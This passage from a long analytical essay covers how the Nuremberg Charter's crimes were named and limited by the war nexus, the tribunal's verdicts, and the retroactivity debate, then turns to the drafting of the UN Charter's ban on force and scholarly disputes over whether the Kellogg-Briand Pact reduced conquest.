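Jackson's draft of 31 July put the offences under the headings "the crime of war", "war crimes" and "crimes against humanity". The day before, the third offence had been called "atrocities against civilian populations". Jackson told the conference that an eminent scholar of international law had suggested the headings. Historians identify the scholar as Lauterpacht, whom Jackson had visited in Cambridge on 29 July.

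Equipo Nizkor's *Minutes of Conference Session of August 2, 1945* records the discussion of what to call the crimes. The Soviet delegates wanted no headings at all, and Nikitchenko remarked that "crime against peace" would in any case be more precise than "crime of war". Lord Jowitt, who had taken over the British delegation after Labour won the election, pointed out that the Soviet professor Trainin had used "crime against peace" in his book, and proposed adopting it. That became the name of the crime Jackson had fought hardest for. The drafters also revived the phrase "crimes against humanity", which the Allies had used against the Ottoman government in 1915.

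### The war nexus

The drafters agreed quickly that the persecution of German Jews had to be part of the case. Maxwell Fyfe said it had shocked the British public and that Jewish organisations had approached him about it. They had difficulty finding a legal ground for punishing a government's treatment of its own people that would not apply to every government.

On 23 July Jackson said that how Germany treated its inhabitants was ordinarily no more America's affair than American problems were Germany's. He said the exterminations concerned other countries because they were part of a plan for an illegal war. His second reason for caution was that there were "regrettable circumstances at times in our own country in which minorities are unfairly treated". In 1945 southern states still segregated Black Americans by law and kept most of them from voting. An unrestricted rule might have given foreigners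 a say in that, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union would not have wanted a foreign court to examine how they treated their own populations. When Maxwell Fyfe asked whether anyone disagreed with covering acts inside Germany that had prepared the way for aggression, nobody objected.

The drafting committee's text of 11 July had already linked persecution to the "common plan", in square brackets, following Bernays's theory of criminal conspiracy. The signed Charter listed two groups of crimes against humanity: murder, enslavement, deportation and other inhumane acts against civilians before or during the war, and persecution for political, racial or religious reasons. These acts were crimes even where local law allowed them, but they had to be connected with another crime within the court's jurisdiction, a requirement known as the war nexus.

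The English and French texts of 8 August had a semicolon after "before or during the war", so the required connection seemed to apply only to persecutions and not to the other acts on the list. On that reading, a massacre of Germans in 1934 would have been an international crime even with no link to any war. The Russian text had a comma, which applied the requirement to the whole list. On 6 October 1945 the four chief prosecutors signed a protocol declaring the Russian version correct. They replaced the English semicolon with a comma and rewrote the French so that the requirement plainly covered both the acts and the persecutions. The semicolon was probably a slip, since Jackson's draft of 31 July has a comma at that point and the earlier American drafts had tied all such atrocities to the war.

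The war nexus suggests that a catastrophe does not fully determine which rule states adopt. It suited the disaster in one respect, because most of the killing took place after 1939 and a connection with the war was easy to show. But the delegates said they required that connection to protect domestic jurisdiction, which governments had been just as anxious to protect before the war. The catastrophe persuaded them to punish officials for crimes against their own country's people, and the war nexus kept this exception to domestic jurisdiction small.

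### The verdicts

The International Military Tribunal held its opening session in Berlin on 18 October 1945 and began the trial at Nuremberg on 20 November. It tried twenty-two men, including Martin Bormann in his absence. The prosecution relied mainly on captured German documents and put about 4,000 in evidence. The judges gave their verdicts on 1 October 1946.

| Count | Defendants charged | Convicted |
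|---|---|---|
| 1. Common plan or conspiracy | 22 | 8 |
| 2. Crimes against peace | 16 | 12 |
| 3. War crimes | 18 | 16 |
| 4. Crimes against humanity | 18 | 16 |

The court sentenced twelve men to death, three to life imprisonment and four to prison terms of ten to twenty years. It acquitted the banker Hjalmar Schacht, the former chancellor Franz von Papen and the broadcaster Hans Fritzsche. The judges called aggression "the supreme international crime", but everyone they sentenced to death had been convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, was the only defendant convicted only of conspiracy and crimes against peace, and he received a life sentence.

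The charge of crimes against humanity rarely mattered on its own either, because most defendants had committed the same acts against foreigners in occupied territory, where they were war crimes. Two convictions rested on the new crime alone. The judges sentenced Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, to death for inciting the murder of Jews while the killing in the east was going on. They gave Baldur von Schirach twenty years for his part in deporting Jews from Vienna. Austria was not at war with Germany when Hitler annexed it, so the judges connected the deportations to the war by treating the annexation as part of the plan of aggression.

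The Nuremberg judges strictly applied the rule that crimes against humanity had to be connected to aggression or war crimes. They accepted that the Nazis had murdered opponents and persecuted Jews before the war, but they did not think the prosecution had proved such a connection, so they made no general finding that acts before September 1939 were crimes against humanity. The court punished nobody for most of what the regime did to Germans in its first six years, including the pogrom of November 1938.

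### Was it retroactive?

The defence lawyers raised nullum crimen sine lege the day before the trial opened, in a joint motion that described the charge of crimes against peace as a penal law made after the deed. The judges rejected the motion but gave their answer in the judgment. It had several parts:

- The Charter bound the court. After the surrender the Allies held the power to make law for Germany, and the judges had to apply what they had made.
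- The maxim was a principle of justice and did not limit what sovereign states could enact. Punishing people who had invaded their neighbours in breach of treaties was not unjust, because "the attacker must know that he is doing wrong".
- In any case the crime was not new. A state that renounced war as an instrument of policy accepted that such a war was illegal, and the people who planned it therefore committed a crime.
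- It did not matter that the Pact mentioned neither crimes nor courts. The Hague convention of 1907 did not mention them either, and military courts had been punishing breaches of its rules for years.
- Individuals could be liable because men commit crimes against international law, and "abstract entities" do not.

The weakest step in the argument is from illegal to criminal. States break trade agreements and fishing treaties without making their ministers criminals, and the 1919 commission had found no crime even in the invasion of Belgium, which broke a treaty. The comparison with the Hague Convention does not justify this step. Armies had tried soldiers for killing prisoners long before 1907, so its drafters could take punishment for granted, but no court had ever convicted anyone of starting a war. Opinion had not clearly changed by 1945 either. Levshin notes that delegates at San Francisco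 considered treating aggressive war as a crime and dropped the idea shortly before the London Charter.

Hermann Jahrreiss, a Cologne law professor who argued this issue for the defence in July 1946, based the best reply on what governments had done. They had met the invasions of Manchuria and Ethiopia with protests, partial sanctions and in some cases recognition, and nobody had proposed putting the Japanese or Italian cabinet on trial. By 1939, he argued, the system for preventing war had collapsed, and states still treated the decision for war as an act of state. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at the Tokyo trial, went further in his 1948 dissent, holding that the Pact had not even made war illegal, because each state remained the judge of its own self-defence.

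Pal's argument goes too far, because a promise does not become empty when the person who made it disputes a breach. The Nuremberg judges reasonably answered that a court must be able to review a claim of self-defence for the law to have any force. Jahrreiss's argument is harder to answer, and the judges' appeal to justice is the most helpful reply. The maxim protects people who could not have known they were doing wrong, and men who staged a Polish attack on a German radio station clearly expected the world to condemn an unprovoked invasion. But knowing that an act is wrong is different from knowing that it carries a personal penalty, and a court could use the same reasoning to punish almost anything that decent people deplore.

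The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's position seems the most defensible. Kelsen, quoted by Levshin, called the rules "certainly a new law", especially in making individuals criminally responsible. But he thought it just to apply them, because leaving those who started the war unpunished would have offended justice more than punishing them under a new rule. On this view, the court reached an acceptable result but gave a partly wrong reason for it. The question made little practical difference, since Hess is the only defendant who would have gone free if the judges had thrown out the aggression charges.

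Crimes against humanity raise the same problem of retroactive law, but in a milder form. Murder was a crime in Germany and everywhere else, so no defendant could say he had thought it innocent. The new elements were an international court's power to judge what officials did to their own country's people, and the rule that domestic law was no excuse.

### Victors' justice

The four victorious powers wrote the law, chose the defendants, and supplied the prosecutors and the judges. Falco helped draft the Charter and then sat as the alternate French judge. Nikitchenko, who had told the conference that the leaders' guilt was already established, became the Soviet judge. He dissented from all three acquittals.

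The court also judged no Allied crimes. The Soviet Union had agreed in a secret protocol of August 1939 to divide Poland with Germany, but when Hess's lawyer offered a copy as evidence, the judges would not admit it. Soviet prosecutors charged the defendants with murdering thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, whom the Soviet secret police had shot. The judges heard witnesses on both sides and left Katyn out of the judgment. The Soviet government admitted responsibility only in 1990. The Allied bombing of German cities did not come before the court. Jackson told the London delegates that he had left the destruction of towns out of one American draft "because I have seen the villages and towns of Germany". The other governments wanted it included, and the Charter listed it as a crime.

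The judges took Allied conduct into account in one case. Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules of submarine warfare, but Admiral Chester Nimitz testified in writing that American submarines had attacked without warning in the Pacific from the first day the United States was at war. The court said it had not based Dönitz's sentence on those breaches.

The trial stands up fairly well to the part of the complaint about fairness to the defendants. They had lawyers, could cross-examine witnesses and gave evidence themselves, and the case rested on documents whose authenticity they seldom disputed. The court also acquitted three of them, which would make little sense in a show trial. Stalin's crimes do not make Göring innocent, but judges from neutral countries would have made a better court, as Kelsen argued at the time.

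The more serious complaint is that the victors applied the rule to others and exempted themselves, and only later practice could answer it. In his opening speech, Jackson said the law would have to condemn aggression by any nation, "including those which sit here now in judgment". No leader of the four powers has since stood trial before an international court for aggression, although each power has used force that many other governments considered unlawful. The London compromise worded the rule generally but created no court that could apply it to the countries that wrote it.

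### From a one-off court to general law

Nineteen more states joined the London agreement. On 11 December 1946 the UN General Assembly, in resolution 95(I), unanimously affirmed the principles of international law recognised in the Nuremberg Charter and judgment. At the Assembly's request, the International Law Commission formulated them as seven Nuremberg Principles in 1950. Under these, among other things, heads of state can be held liable, superior orders are no defence if the person had a real moral choice, and crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity are all punishable. However, the Commission said its job was to formulate the principles, not to judge whether they were law, and the Assembly asked governments to comment on the text but did not adopt it.

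At Tokyo an international tribunal convicted twenty-four Japanese leaders of crimes against peace in 1948. The United States Military Tribunals, which held twelve further trials at Nuremberg, convicted a few officials of the same crime and acquitted the industrialists and generals. Aggression then almost disappeared from the courts while governments argued for decades over a definition. Levshin describes one camp of scholars who date the crime from 1945 and another who consider Nuremberg an anomaly and date the crime from 2010, when members of the International Criminal Court agreed on a definition at Kampala in Uganda. He argues that the crime was born in 1945 but became a fully realised norm only in 2010. The court has been able to try aggression since 2018, but it can try nationals of non-member states, such as the United States, Russia and China, only if the Security Council refers the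 case. To get round that limit, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in June 2025 to set up a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine.

Courts kept prosecuting crimes against humanity, unlike aggression, and the required link to war eventually fell away. The Allied occupation authorities left the link out of Control Council Law No. 10 in December 1945, although the American judges who applied that law disagreed about whether they could punish acts from before the war. The International Law Commission kept the link in its 1950 Principles but dropped it from a draft code in 1954. The Security Council required armed conflict again for the Yugoslavia tribunal in 1993, but not for the Rwanda tribunal a year later. In the Tadić case in 1995, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that customary law no longer required a link to international war, and perhaps not to any conflict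 at all. China and several other states tried to restore a link during the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court but failed. The court's statute instead requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population.

States are only now preparing to negotiate a convention that would oblige every party to prevent and punish crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission adopted draft articles for one in 2019, after five years' work. The draft uses the International Criminal Court's definition and would apply in peace as well as war. It would require each state to make the crimes punishable under its own law and either try suspects or hand them over. For several years the General Assembly's legal committee, which works by consensus, only took note of the draft because a small number of states opposed negotiations. In December 2024 the Assembly agreed without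 a vote to hold a treaty conference in two three-week sessions, in 2028 and 2029, with preparatory meetings starting in January 2026. The convention is therefore unlikely before 2029, more than eighty years after the Nuremberg judgment.

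## How did states agree the UN Charter's ban on force?

On 26 June 1945, delegates of fifty states signed the UN Charter in San Francisco. Four-power talks on how to punish the leaders of a defeated enemy opened in London the same day. The Charter's ban on force was a rule for every government's future conduct, and hardly any of the delegates had opposed it in principle. They had argued about who could still use force lawfully and who could stop them.

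### From the Atlantic Charter to Dumbarton Oaks

In August 1941, while the United States was still neutral, Roosevelt and Churchill met on warships off Newfoundland. On 14 August they issued a joint declaration, soon known as the Atlantic Charter. In its last point they stated their belief that all nations "must come to the abandonment of the use of force". The declaration set out aims but imposed no obligations. On 1 January 1942, less than four weeks after Pearl Harbor, twenty-six governments fighting the Axis endorsed these aims in the Declaration by United Nations, which gave the later organisation its name. More governments joined later, including Brazil, Bolivia and Iran in 1943, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1946-47.

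The US State Department did much of the early planning. It set up its first committee on the post-war order in January 1940, before Germany attacked France. In October 1943 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China promised in Moscow to create a general international organisation. They also promised that after the war they would not use their armies in other countries except for the purposes of their declaration and after consulting one another.

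Officials of the four governments turned these promises into a draft at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not at war with Japan and would not meet with the Chinese, so the Americans and British negotiated with each in turn. Wright (1945) recounts in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant* that Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, published the draft and invited the peoples of all countries to discuss it.

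The *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944), in a copy kept by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), already contain most of the later system. Members would settle disputes peacefully and refrain from the threat or use of force. An eleven-member Security Council, with permanent seats for the great powers, would decide when peace was in danger and could order sanctions or military action. Members would promise the Council troops in advance and, unlike League members, would have to accept its decisions.

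### How the wording changed

The sentence that became Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter changed in one important respect between October 1944 and June 1945.

| Part of the rule | Dumbarton Oaks, October 1944 | San Francisco, June 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | "in their international relations" | Unchanged |
| Forbidden conduct | "the threat or use of force" | Unchanged |
| Specific protection | None | "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state" |
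| General test | "in any manner inconsistent with the purposes of the Organization" | "or in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations" |

The change from "war" to "force" therefore came before San Francisco. It closed the loophole that Italy had used at Corfu and Japan in Manchuria, because a ban on force applies whatever the attacker calls the operation.

The Charter also banned threats of force, which closed another gap. Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions to Germany in 1938 without a battle, and in March 1939 its president accepted German occupation after Hitler threatened to bomb Prague. American states had already tried to deal with such coercion in the Montevideo Convention of 1933, in which they agreed not to recognise territory another state had gained by arms or by threatening diplomatic demands.

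The ban on force did not cover economic measures, however. Brazil proposed adding them, which would have protected weaker countries from trade pressure by stronger ones, but the committee rejected this by 26 votes to 2.

The phrase about territory and independence came from the smaller states. Under the Dumbarton Oaks text, force was unlawful only if it was inconsistent with the organisation's purposes, and the main purpose was to maintain peace and security. A great power might have claimed that taking a province from its neighbour served that purpose. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had justified handing over Czech territory in much the same way. Australia proposed explicitly banning force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and other small states proposed similar amendments.

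Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, led this effort. In *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, Dee counts the change among the 26 of Australia's 38 formal amendments that the conference adopted, accepted in principle or made unnecessary by other changes.

Woodrow Wilson had used similar wording in January 1918, when the last of his Fourteen Points called for mutual guarantees of "political independence and territorial integrity" to great and small states alike, and the League Covenant had used nearly the same phrase. But League members had promised to preserve one another's territory, while UN members promised only not to attack it. New Zealand wanted members to promise to resist every act of aggression collectively. A majority of the committee voted for this, but not the required two-thirds, so the ban gave small states no such guarantee.

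Their amendment also left room for a government to argue that a brief raid or a rescue mission is lawful because it threatens neither a state's territory nor its independence. The American delegate in the committee tried to forestall this argument by explaining that the drafters meant the prohibition to be absolute and all-inclusive, and that the words "or in any other manner" were there to prevent loopholes.

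Another delegate called the phrasing "unhappy". *Back to San Francisco* (2018) argues from the conference debates that the drafters banned only unilateral force. On that reading, Article 2(4) never covered self-defence or action ordered by the Security Council, so these are not exceptions to it. The committee's report supports this, since it ruled out the "unilateral use of force" and stated that legitimate self-defence remained unimpaired. A limited raid without the Council's approval would still be banned on this reading, because it is unilateral.

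### Self-defence and the Latin American crisis

The Dumbarton Oaks proposals did not mention self-defence, because their drafters considered the right self-evident. The Charter's self-defence clause, Article 51, resulted from a dispute over regional alliances.

The Dumbarton Oaks text allowed regional organisations to take enforcement action only with the Security Council's authorisation. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that each permanent member could veto the Council's decisions on enforcement. A few weeks later, in Mexico City, the American republics adopted the Act of Chapultepec, under which they would treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If another state then invaded Uruguay, for example, a Soviet veto could make it unlawful for the alliance to take enforcement action.

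According to Josef Kunz's *Individual and Collective Self-Defense in Article 51 of the Charter* (1947), the Latin American governments at first feared that the Council would override their system, but soon worried more that a veto would stop the Council from acting and leave them unable to act themselves.

The Soviet Union had a similar concern about Europe. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Second Four-Power Consultative Meeting on Charter Proposals* (1945) record that on 3 May the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to exempt existing treaties against renewed aggression by the enemy states. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, wanted the exemption to cover later treaties too, such as one Britain might make with France. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican in the American delegation, said the question should be considered with a related one left over from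 the previous evening, and the ministers sent both to a subcommittee.

If European alliances could act without the Council, the Latin Americans could reasonably ask for the same freedom. Vandenberg supported them, and the delegation needed Republican votes in the Senate. But exempting every regional group would have let each bloc police its own area, leaving the Council with little to do. Negotiators instead based the exemption on a right that belonged to every state. Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs" until the Council has acted, and requires states to report to the Council any measures they take in self-defense.

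Kunz credits the United States with this proposal, while Dee says the British delegation supplied the formula. Both are partly right, since American officials had the idea of using self-defence and British officials rewrote their draft. On 23 May Alberto Lleras Camargo, the Colombian foreign minister who chaired the committee on regional arrangements, explained what his side had gained. He said an attack on one American state was an attack on all, so each could use its right of self-defence to help the victim. The other Latin American delegates agreed.

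Kunz thought Article 51 was an important advance on the 1920s. He remarked that because each state decided for itself what counted as self-defence under the Kellogg-Briand Pact, one could ask whether it was possible to violate the Pact at all. Article 51 limited the right of self-defence to cases of armed attack and gave the Security Council some control over it.

He also saw weaknesses in Article 51. He thought "collective self-defence" was a poor name, because helping another country is not self-defence, and that the word "inherent" obscured the limits the Charter set on the right. On his reading, a state could not respond to an attack that was only imminent. Lawyers still disagree about this, and those who would allow earlier action rely on the word "inherent". He worried most that states could fight on to victory and impose a peace treaty if the Council failed to act, and that Article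 51 could support a new system of alliances in place of collective security. The United States and its allies based NATO on Article 51 when they founded it in 1949.

### The veto

The Dumbarton Oaks negotiators left the Security Council's voting rules open. Under the Yalta formula, procedural decisions needed any seven of the eleven votes, and all other decisions needed seven votes including those of all five permanent members. A party to a dispute had to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully, so a permanent member that invaded its neighbour could veto sanctions against itself.

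According to *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate* (Scott, 2007), 17 of the 44 states present at the opening of the conference offered amendments to the formula. Some wanted to abolish the veto. Evatt accepted it for sanctions and military action, since nobody could force a great power to fight, but he opposed it for attempts at mediation. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he told the press. A subcommittee asked the sponsoring powers 23 questions about how the veto would work.

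The questions exposed a disagreement among the great powers. The Soviet delegation claimed that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised this with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin gave way. On 7 June the sponsors promised that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. They kept the veto over decisions on peaceful settlement because these might eventually lead to enforcement.

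By then the great powers had made clear to the other delegations that there would be no organisation without the veto. Senator Tom Connally, another American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy as he spoke. On 12 June the committee rejected Evatt's amendment to exempt peaceful settlement from the veto by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions.

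There was a serious case for the veto. Trying to enforce the ban against the United States or the Soviet Union would have meant another world war. American officials remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and neither Washington nor Moscow would join a body that could order it to fight. But although Article 2(4) binds all members equally, the veto means the Council can enforce it only against those that no permanent member wants to protect.

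*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) argues that the number, holders and scope of the vetoes were not inevitable, and notes that the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 worked without any. That comparison is weak, because the Hague conferences could not order anyone to impose sanctions, and a state could leave the main convention at a year's notice. The argument about scope is stronger, because Stalin's concession in June shows that at least one part of the veto was negotiable, and Evatt's proposal would have left the great powers' control over military action untouched. Some veto on enforcement was probably unavoidable, but it probably did not have to extend to mediation.

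### What governments got for their signatures

The permanent members received secure seats and a veto over both enforcement and amendments to the Charter. The American republics kept their alliance. Smaller states got explicit protection of their territory written into the ban, and the General Assembly gained the right to discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope. Smaller states could also vote on the text paragraph by paragraph, in committees where each state had one vote and changes needed a two-thirds majority. In 1919, by contrast, a committee dominated by the victors had written the League Covenant, and the other governments had no chance to amend it.

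Governments also protected their control over domestic affairs. Australia restricted immigration largely to white people, and its ministers feared that if an aggressor threatened war over that policy, the Security Council would gain jurisdiction and might recommend concessions. In a cable to his government, *Evatt to External Affairs*, Evatt warned that Australia could not possibly ratify a charter with such provisions. He was the most prominent defender of small states, but he was also defending a racial policy against outside interference when he campaigned for the rule on domestic jurisdiction that became Article 2(7). A large majority supported the rule.

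The rule was meant to cover more states than took part in the conference. The great powers had invited governments that had joined the war against the Axis, and the conference added a few more, so neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland took no part. Germany and Japan were also absent, and under Article 107 the Charter did not restrict what the victors did to them as a result of the war. *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations*, which the British government presented to Parliament in 1945, records that all fifty states signed without reservations.

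### The drafts and the war

The dates do not fit well with the common description of the Charter as the world's response to the death camps and the atomic bomb.

| Date | Drafting and agreement | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 1941 | Atlantic Charter | The United States is neutral; Germany has been fighting the Soviet Union for seven weeks |
| 7 October 1944 | Dumbarton Oaks proposals, including the ban on the threat or use of force | Seven months before Germany surrenders |
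| 11 February 1945 | Yalta conference ends with agreement on the veto | Two weeks after Soviet troops reach Auschwitz |
| 7 May 1945 | San Francisco delegates begin substantive work | Germany signs its surrender at Reims |
| 26 June 1945 | Fifty states sign the UN Charter; the London Conference opens | The war against Japan continues |
| 16 July 1945 | | First atomic test, in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima |
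| 8 August 1945 | Four powers sign the Nuremberg Charter; Truman ratifies the UN Charter | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 24 October 1945 | UN Charter enters into force | Seven weeks after Japan's formal surrender |

The U.S. State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor* gives the dates for the San Francisco conference and American ratification. The Nuremberg Charter was signed two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, but its drafters had been working on it since June. The Soviet Union signed it on the day it declared war on Japan, although their neutrality pact still had months to run. The Soviet Union had already signed the UN Charter, which was not yet in force.

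Almost all of Article 2(4) had been written by October 1944, and the phrase that delegates added in 1945 dated from 1918. The United Nations' (1955) official index of conference papers lists a skeleton first draft of the whole Charter on 29 May and a second on 4 June, so the later work was largely fitting the agreed parts together.

The Holocaust is an unlikely cause of the ban on force, because Article 2(4) does not cover a government's violence against its own people. The ban had also been in print for more than six months when newsreels from Bergen-Belsen appeared, in the weeks around the opening of the conference. The newsreels may have helped the campaign for human rights provisions. On 3 May the American delegation was asking the other great powers for a specific reference to a human rights commission, and the final Charter included one.

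When the Charter's wording reflects particular events, they are usually the failures of the 1930s. China proposed letting the Security Council order provisional measures to stop a crisis from getting worse, and its delegates told the other powers that the idea came from the League's experience in Manchuria. The proposal became Article 40. The choice of "force" over "war" was a response to the same experience, so lawyers could have written both rules in 1933.

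But the dates do not show that states would have accepted these rules without the war. By October 1944 it had lasted five years and killed tens of millions of people, so the drafters already knew how destructive it was. Roosevelt's officials also wanted an agreement before the fighting ended, while the allies still needed one another. The last months of the war could not have been the source of the text, but the dates do not show how much the earlier years influenced governments' decision to sign it.

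The atomic bomb is easier to exclude as an influence on the Charter. Truman received his first full briefing on it on 25 April 1945, the day the San Francisco conference opened, and nearly all the delegates knew nothing about it when they signed. John Foster Dulles, who advised the American delegation and later became secretary of state, said in 1953 that the delegates had written a "pre-atomic age charter". He was confident that they would have made the disarmament provisions far more emphatic if they had known about the bomb.

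## Did the ban on war change what states do, and from when?

Most of the governments that signed the UN Charter had already renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and many had since fought in the Second World War. Their signatures alone therefore show little about how they would behave. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* that the Pact still changed states' behaviour, and that 1928 was the turning point. Their critics mostly accept that conquest declined, but disagree with them and with one another about when and why.

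### The case for 1928

The argument relies more on incentives than on obedience. Conquest used to give good title to land, and Stimson's refusal to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria threatened to end that. Hathaway and Shapiro, replying to three reviewers of their book in Jackson, Gorman and colleagues' *Roundtable XXI-15* (2019), point out that a conqueror without recognition can't easily sell the territory's resources, or even get mail delivered there. In *The Internationalists vs. the Realists and Neocons* (2017), they accept that some governments may have given up conquest out of respect for the law, and others only because it no longer benefited them.

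To test this, they and eighteen Yale law students studied more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014. They counted a transfer as a conquest if it happened during an armed conflict or through some lesser use of force.

| Period | Conquests a year | Territory conquered a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 sq km |
| 1929–1948 | 1.15 | Slightly less |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 sq km |

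Before the Pact, states conquered an area nearly the size of Italy in an average year. Hathaway and Shapiro also estimate, in *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (syndicated in Gulf News), that a single state's risk of suffering a conquest fell from 1.33 per cent a year to 0.17 per cent, or from about one conquest in a human lifetime to one or two in a thousand years. Part of that fall reflects the growing number of states, but conquests themselves also fell by more than three-quarters.

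The period from 1929 to 1948 is the difficulty for their theory. For twenty years after the Pact the rate of conquest hardly changed.

### Why the borders went back

Hathaway and Shapiro reply that almost none of the conquests of those twenty years lasted. After the war the Allies returned Manchuria to China, freed Ethiopia from Italy and undid Germany's conquests across Europe. They reversed even conquests from before 1939, since Japan had taken Manchuria in 1931 and Italy had invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The United States, Britain and France took almost no territory for themselves. The Soviet Union was the exception, and Hathaway and Shapiro say the other Allies saw its gains as regrettable departures from the law.

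Two reviewers, Glennon (2017) in *How Not to End War* and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law*, object that the Axis countries gave up their conquests because they lost the war. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves accept that the outlawing of war would have failed if the Allies had lost.

Defeat explains why Germany, Italy and Japan lost their gains, but not why most of the winners declined to take them. The victors of the First World War had divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves, under League supervision. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Britain and the United States promised to seek no territory. Ideas about what a victor could take had changed, and law is plausibly part of the reason.

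It is harder to show that the change dates from 1928. Mulder's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a later part of the review essay that criticised the book's picture of the old order, finds seventeen transfers and four exchanges of territory between March 1921, when Poland made peace with Soviet Russia, and April 1928, and only two cases involving force. The United States annexed Kingman Reef in the Pacific, and Lithuania occupied the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. These two cases involved about 2,850 square kilometres in total.

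This weakens the argument from the restored borders. If force had hardly moved any borders since 1921, the borders of 1928 were much the same as those of 1923. The Allies' return to them is as consistent with the League Covenant, whose members had already promised to respect one another's territory, as with the Pact.

### What counts as a conquest

Glennon also argues that conquest disappears from Hathaway and Shapiro's account largely because they define it narrowly. They count only formal transfers of territory and leave out wars in which the victor claimed no sovereignty, wars that NATO or another multinational body carried out or approved, wars of independence, and threats that made a state give in without a fight. He lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American invasions of Panama and Iraq, and North Vietnam's conquest of the South among the excluded wars. A government can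 control a country without annexing it, as Moscow did in much of eastern Europe after 1945.

Stephen Wertheim, a historian of American foreign policy, makes a related complaint in the roundtable. The Pact renounced war and did not mention conquest, so he objects that the authors have changed the test of its success. They answer that states used to go to war mainly to gain land, and that removing the main reward for war was a success even if other wars continued.

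Counting transfers of territory is a fair way to check whether states stopped gaining title by force, because the old right of conquest was a right to legal title. But Article 2(4) forbids every invasion outside the Charter's exceptions, whether or not the invader keeps any land, and the count leaves out most of these invasions.

Glennon prefers to count deaths, using data from the Correlates of War project, a database of armed conflicts since 1816 that Hathaway and Shapiro also use. The 47 wars between states that began between 1820 and 1929 killed about 10.5 million people in battle, or 224,000 per war. The 48 that began between 1930 and 2004 killed about 21.5 million, or 449,000 per war, so the average war was twice as deadly after the Pact.

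However, the Second World War accounts for 16.6 million of the later deaths. Leaving it out lowers the later average to about 104,000, less than half the earlier figure. But a fair comparison would also leave out the First World War, which killed about 8.6 million people in battle. That lowers the earlier average to roughly 43,000, and the later wars look deadlier again. Because these averages depend so heavily on two wars, they are weak evidence of a treaty's effect.

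The number of wars is also ambiguous evidence of the ban's effect. Glennon cites researchers who counted 37 new wars between states in the seven decades before 1928 and 45 in the seven decades from 1928. But by his own figures, the number of states rose from 73 in 1928 to 195 in 2017, so many more pairs of countries could have fought.

### Later dates and other causes

Several critics date the change to the years after 1945. Boot (2017), in *When the Governments of the World Agreed to Banish War*, quotes Hathaway and Shapiro's own statement that the frequency of conquest did not fall decisively until 1948. He also quotes their description of the Pact as a "speed bump" and the Second World War as "the stop sign". Bradley (2018), in *The Internationalists*, a review in the American Journal of International Law, reports that Stephen Walt, a realist scholar of international relations, thought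 their evidence did not come close to proving their case.

Boot credits American troops in Europe and Asia, and alliances such as NATO, with keeping the peace. Other common explanations are nuclear weapons, trade, the spread of democracy and the end of the colonial empires. Gunitsky complains that Hathaway and Shapiro never try to separate the Pact's effect from these, either with statistics or by tracing how particular governments made decisions.

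They have two main replies:

- The rules changed too early for these explanations. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the new legal order began to form in 1932 and was complete by 1945, so neither NATO nor nuclear weapons can have created it.
- Power doesn't explain what powerful states want. The United States took a large part of Mexico after the war of 1846, which Hathaway and Shapiro attribute to unpaid debts. A century later it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to take anyone's land.

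The first reply shows that nuclear weapons and NATO did not cause the change in the rules, but the critics are asking why states' behaviour changed. Conquest became rare in the late 1940s, when the UN, the American alliances, nuclear weapons and decolonisation all arrived within a few years. Because there is only one history to study, nobody can measure how much each contributed.

The second reply is stronger. A theory based on military power has to explain why the most powerful country no longer wanted what it had wanted in 1846. But the explanation could be that attitudes changed and the law merely recorded it, which is the view of the political scientist John Mueller, who contributed to the roundtable. He notes that serious writers in Europe and America praised war as noble and healthy before 1914 and rarely did after 1918. Even Hitler felt he had to say publicly that he loved peace. Mueller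 thinks the world would have turned out much the same if nobody had signed the Pact.

Hathaway and Shapiro reject that test. They say that if two fires would each have burned down a house, both are causes of its destruction. They concede that some other limit on war would probably have followed eventually, but they doubt that, without the Pact, Stimson would have refused to recognise Manchukuo, since he cited the Pact as his reason.

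A contributor to Just Security looked through the secret diary of Kido Koichi, a court official close to Emperor Hirohito, for the months of the Manchurian crisis and found no mention of the Pact. Kido worried about the army, coup attempts and punishment by the League, and he paid some attention to Stimson's statement. This is only one diary, and the contributor offers it only as a quick check, but it suggests that the Pact mattered to the Japanese government, if at all, through what other governments did with it.

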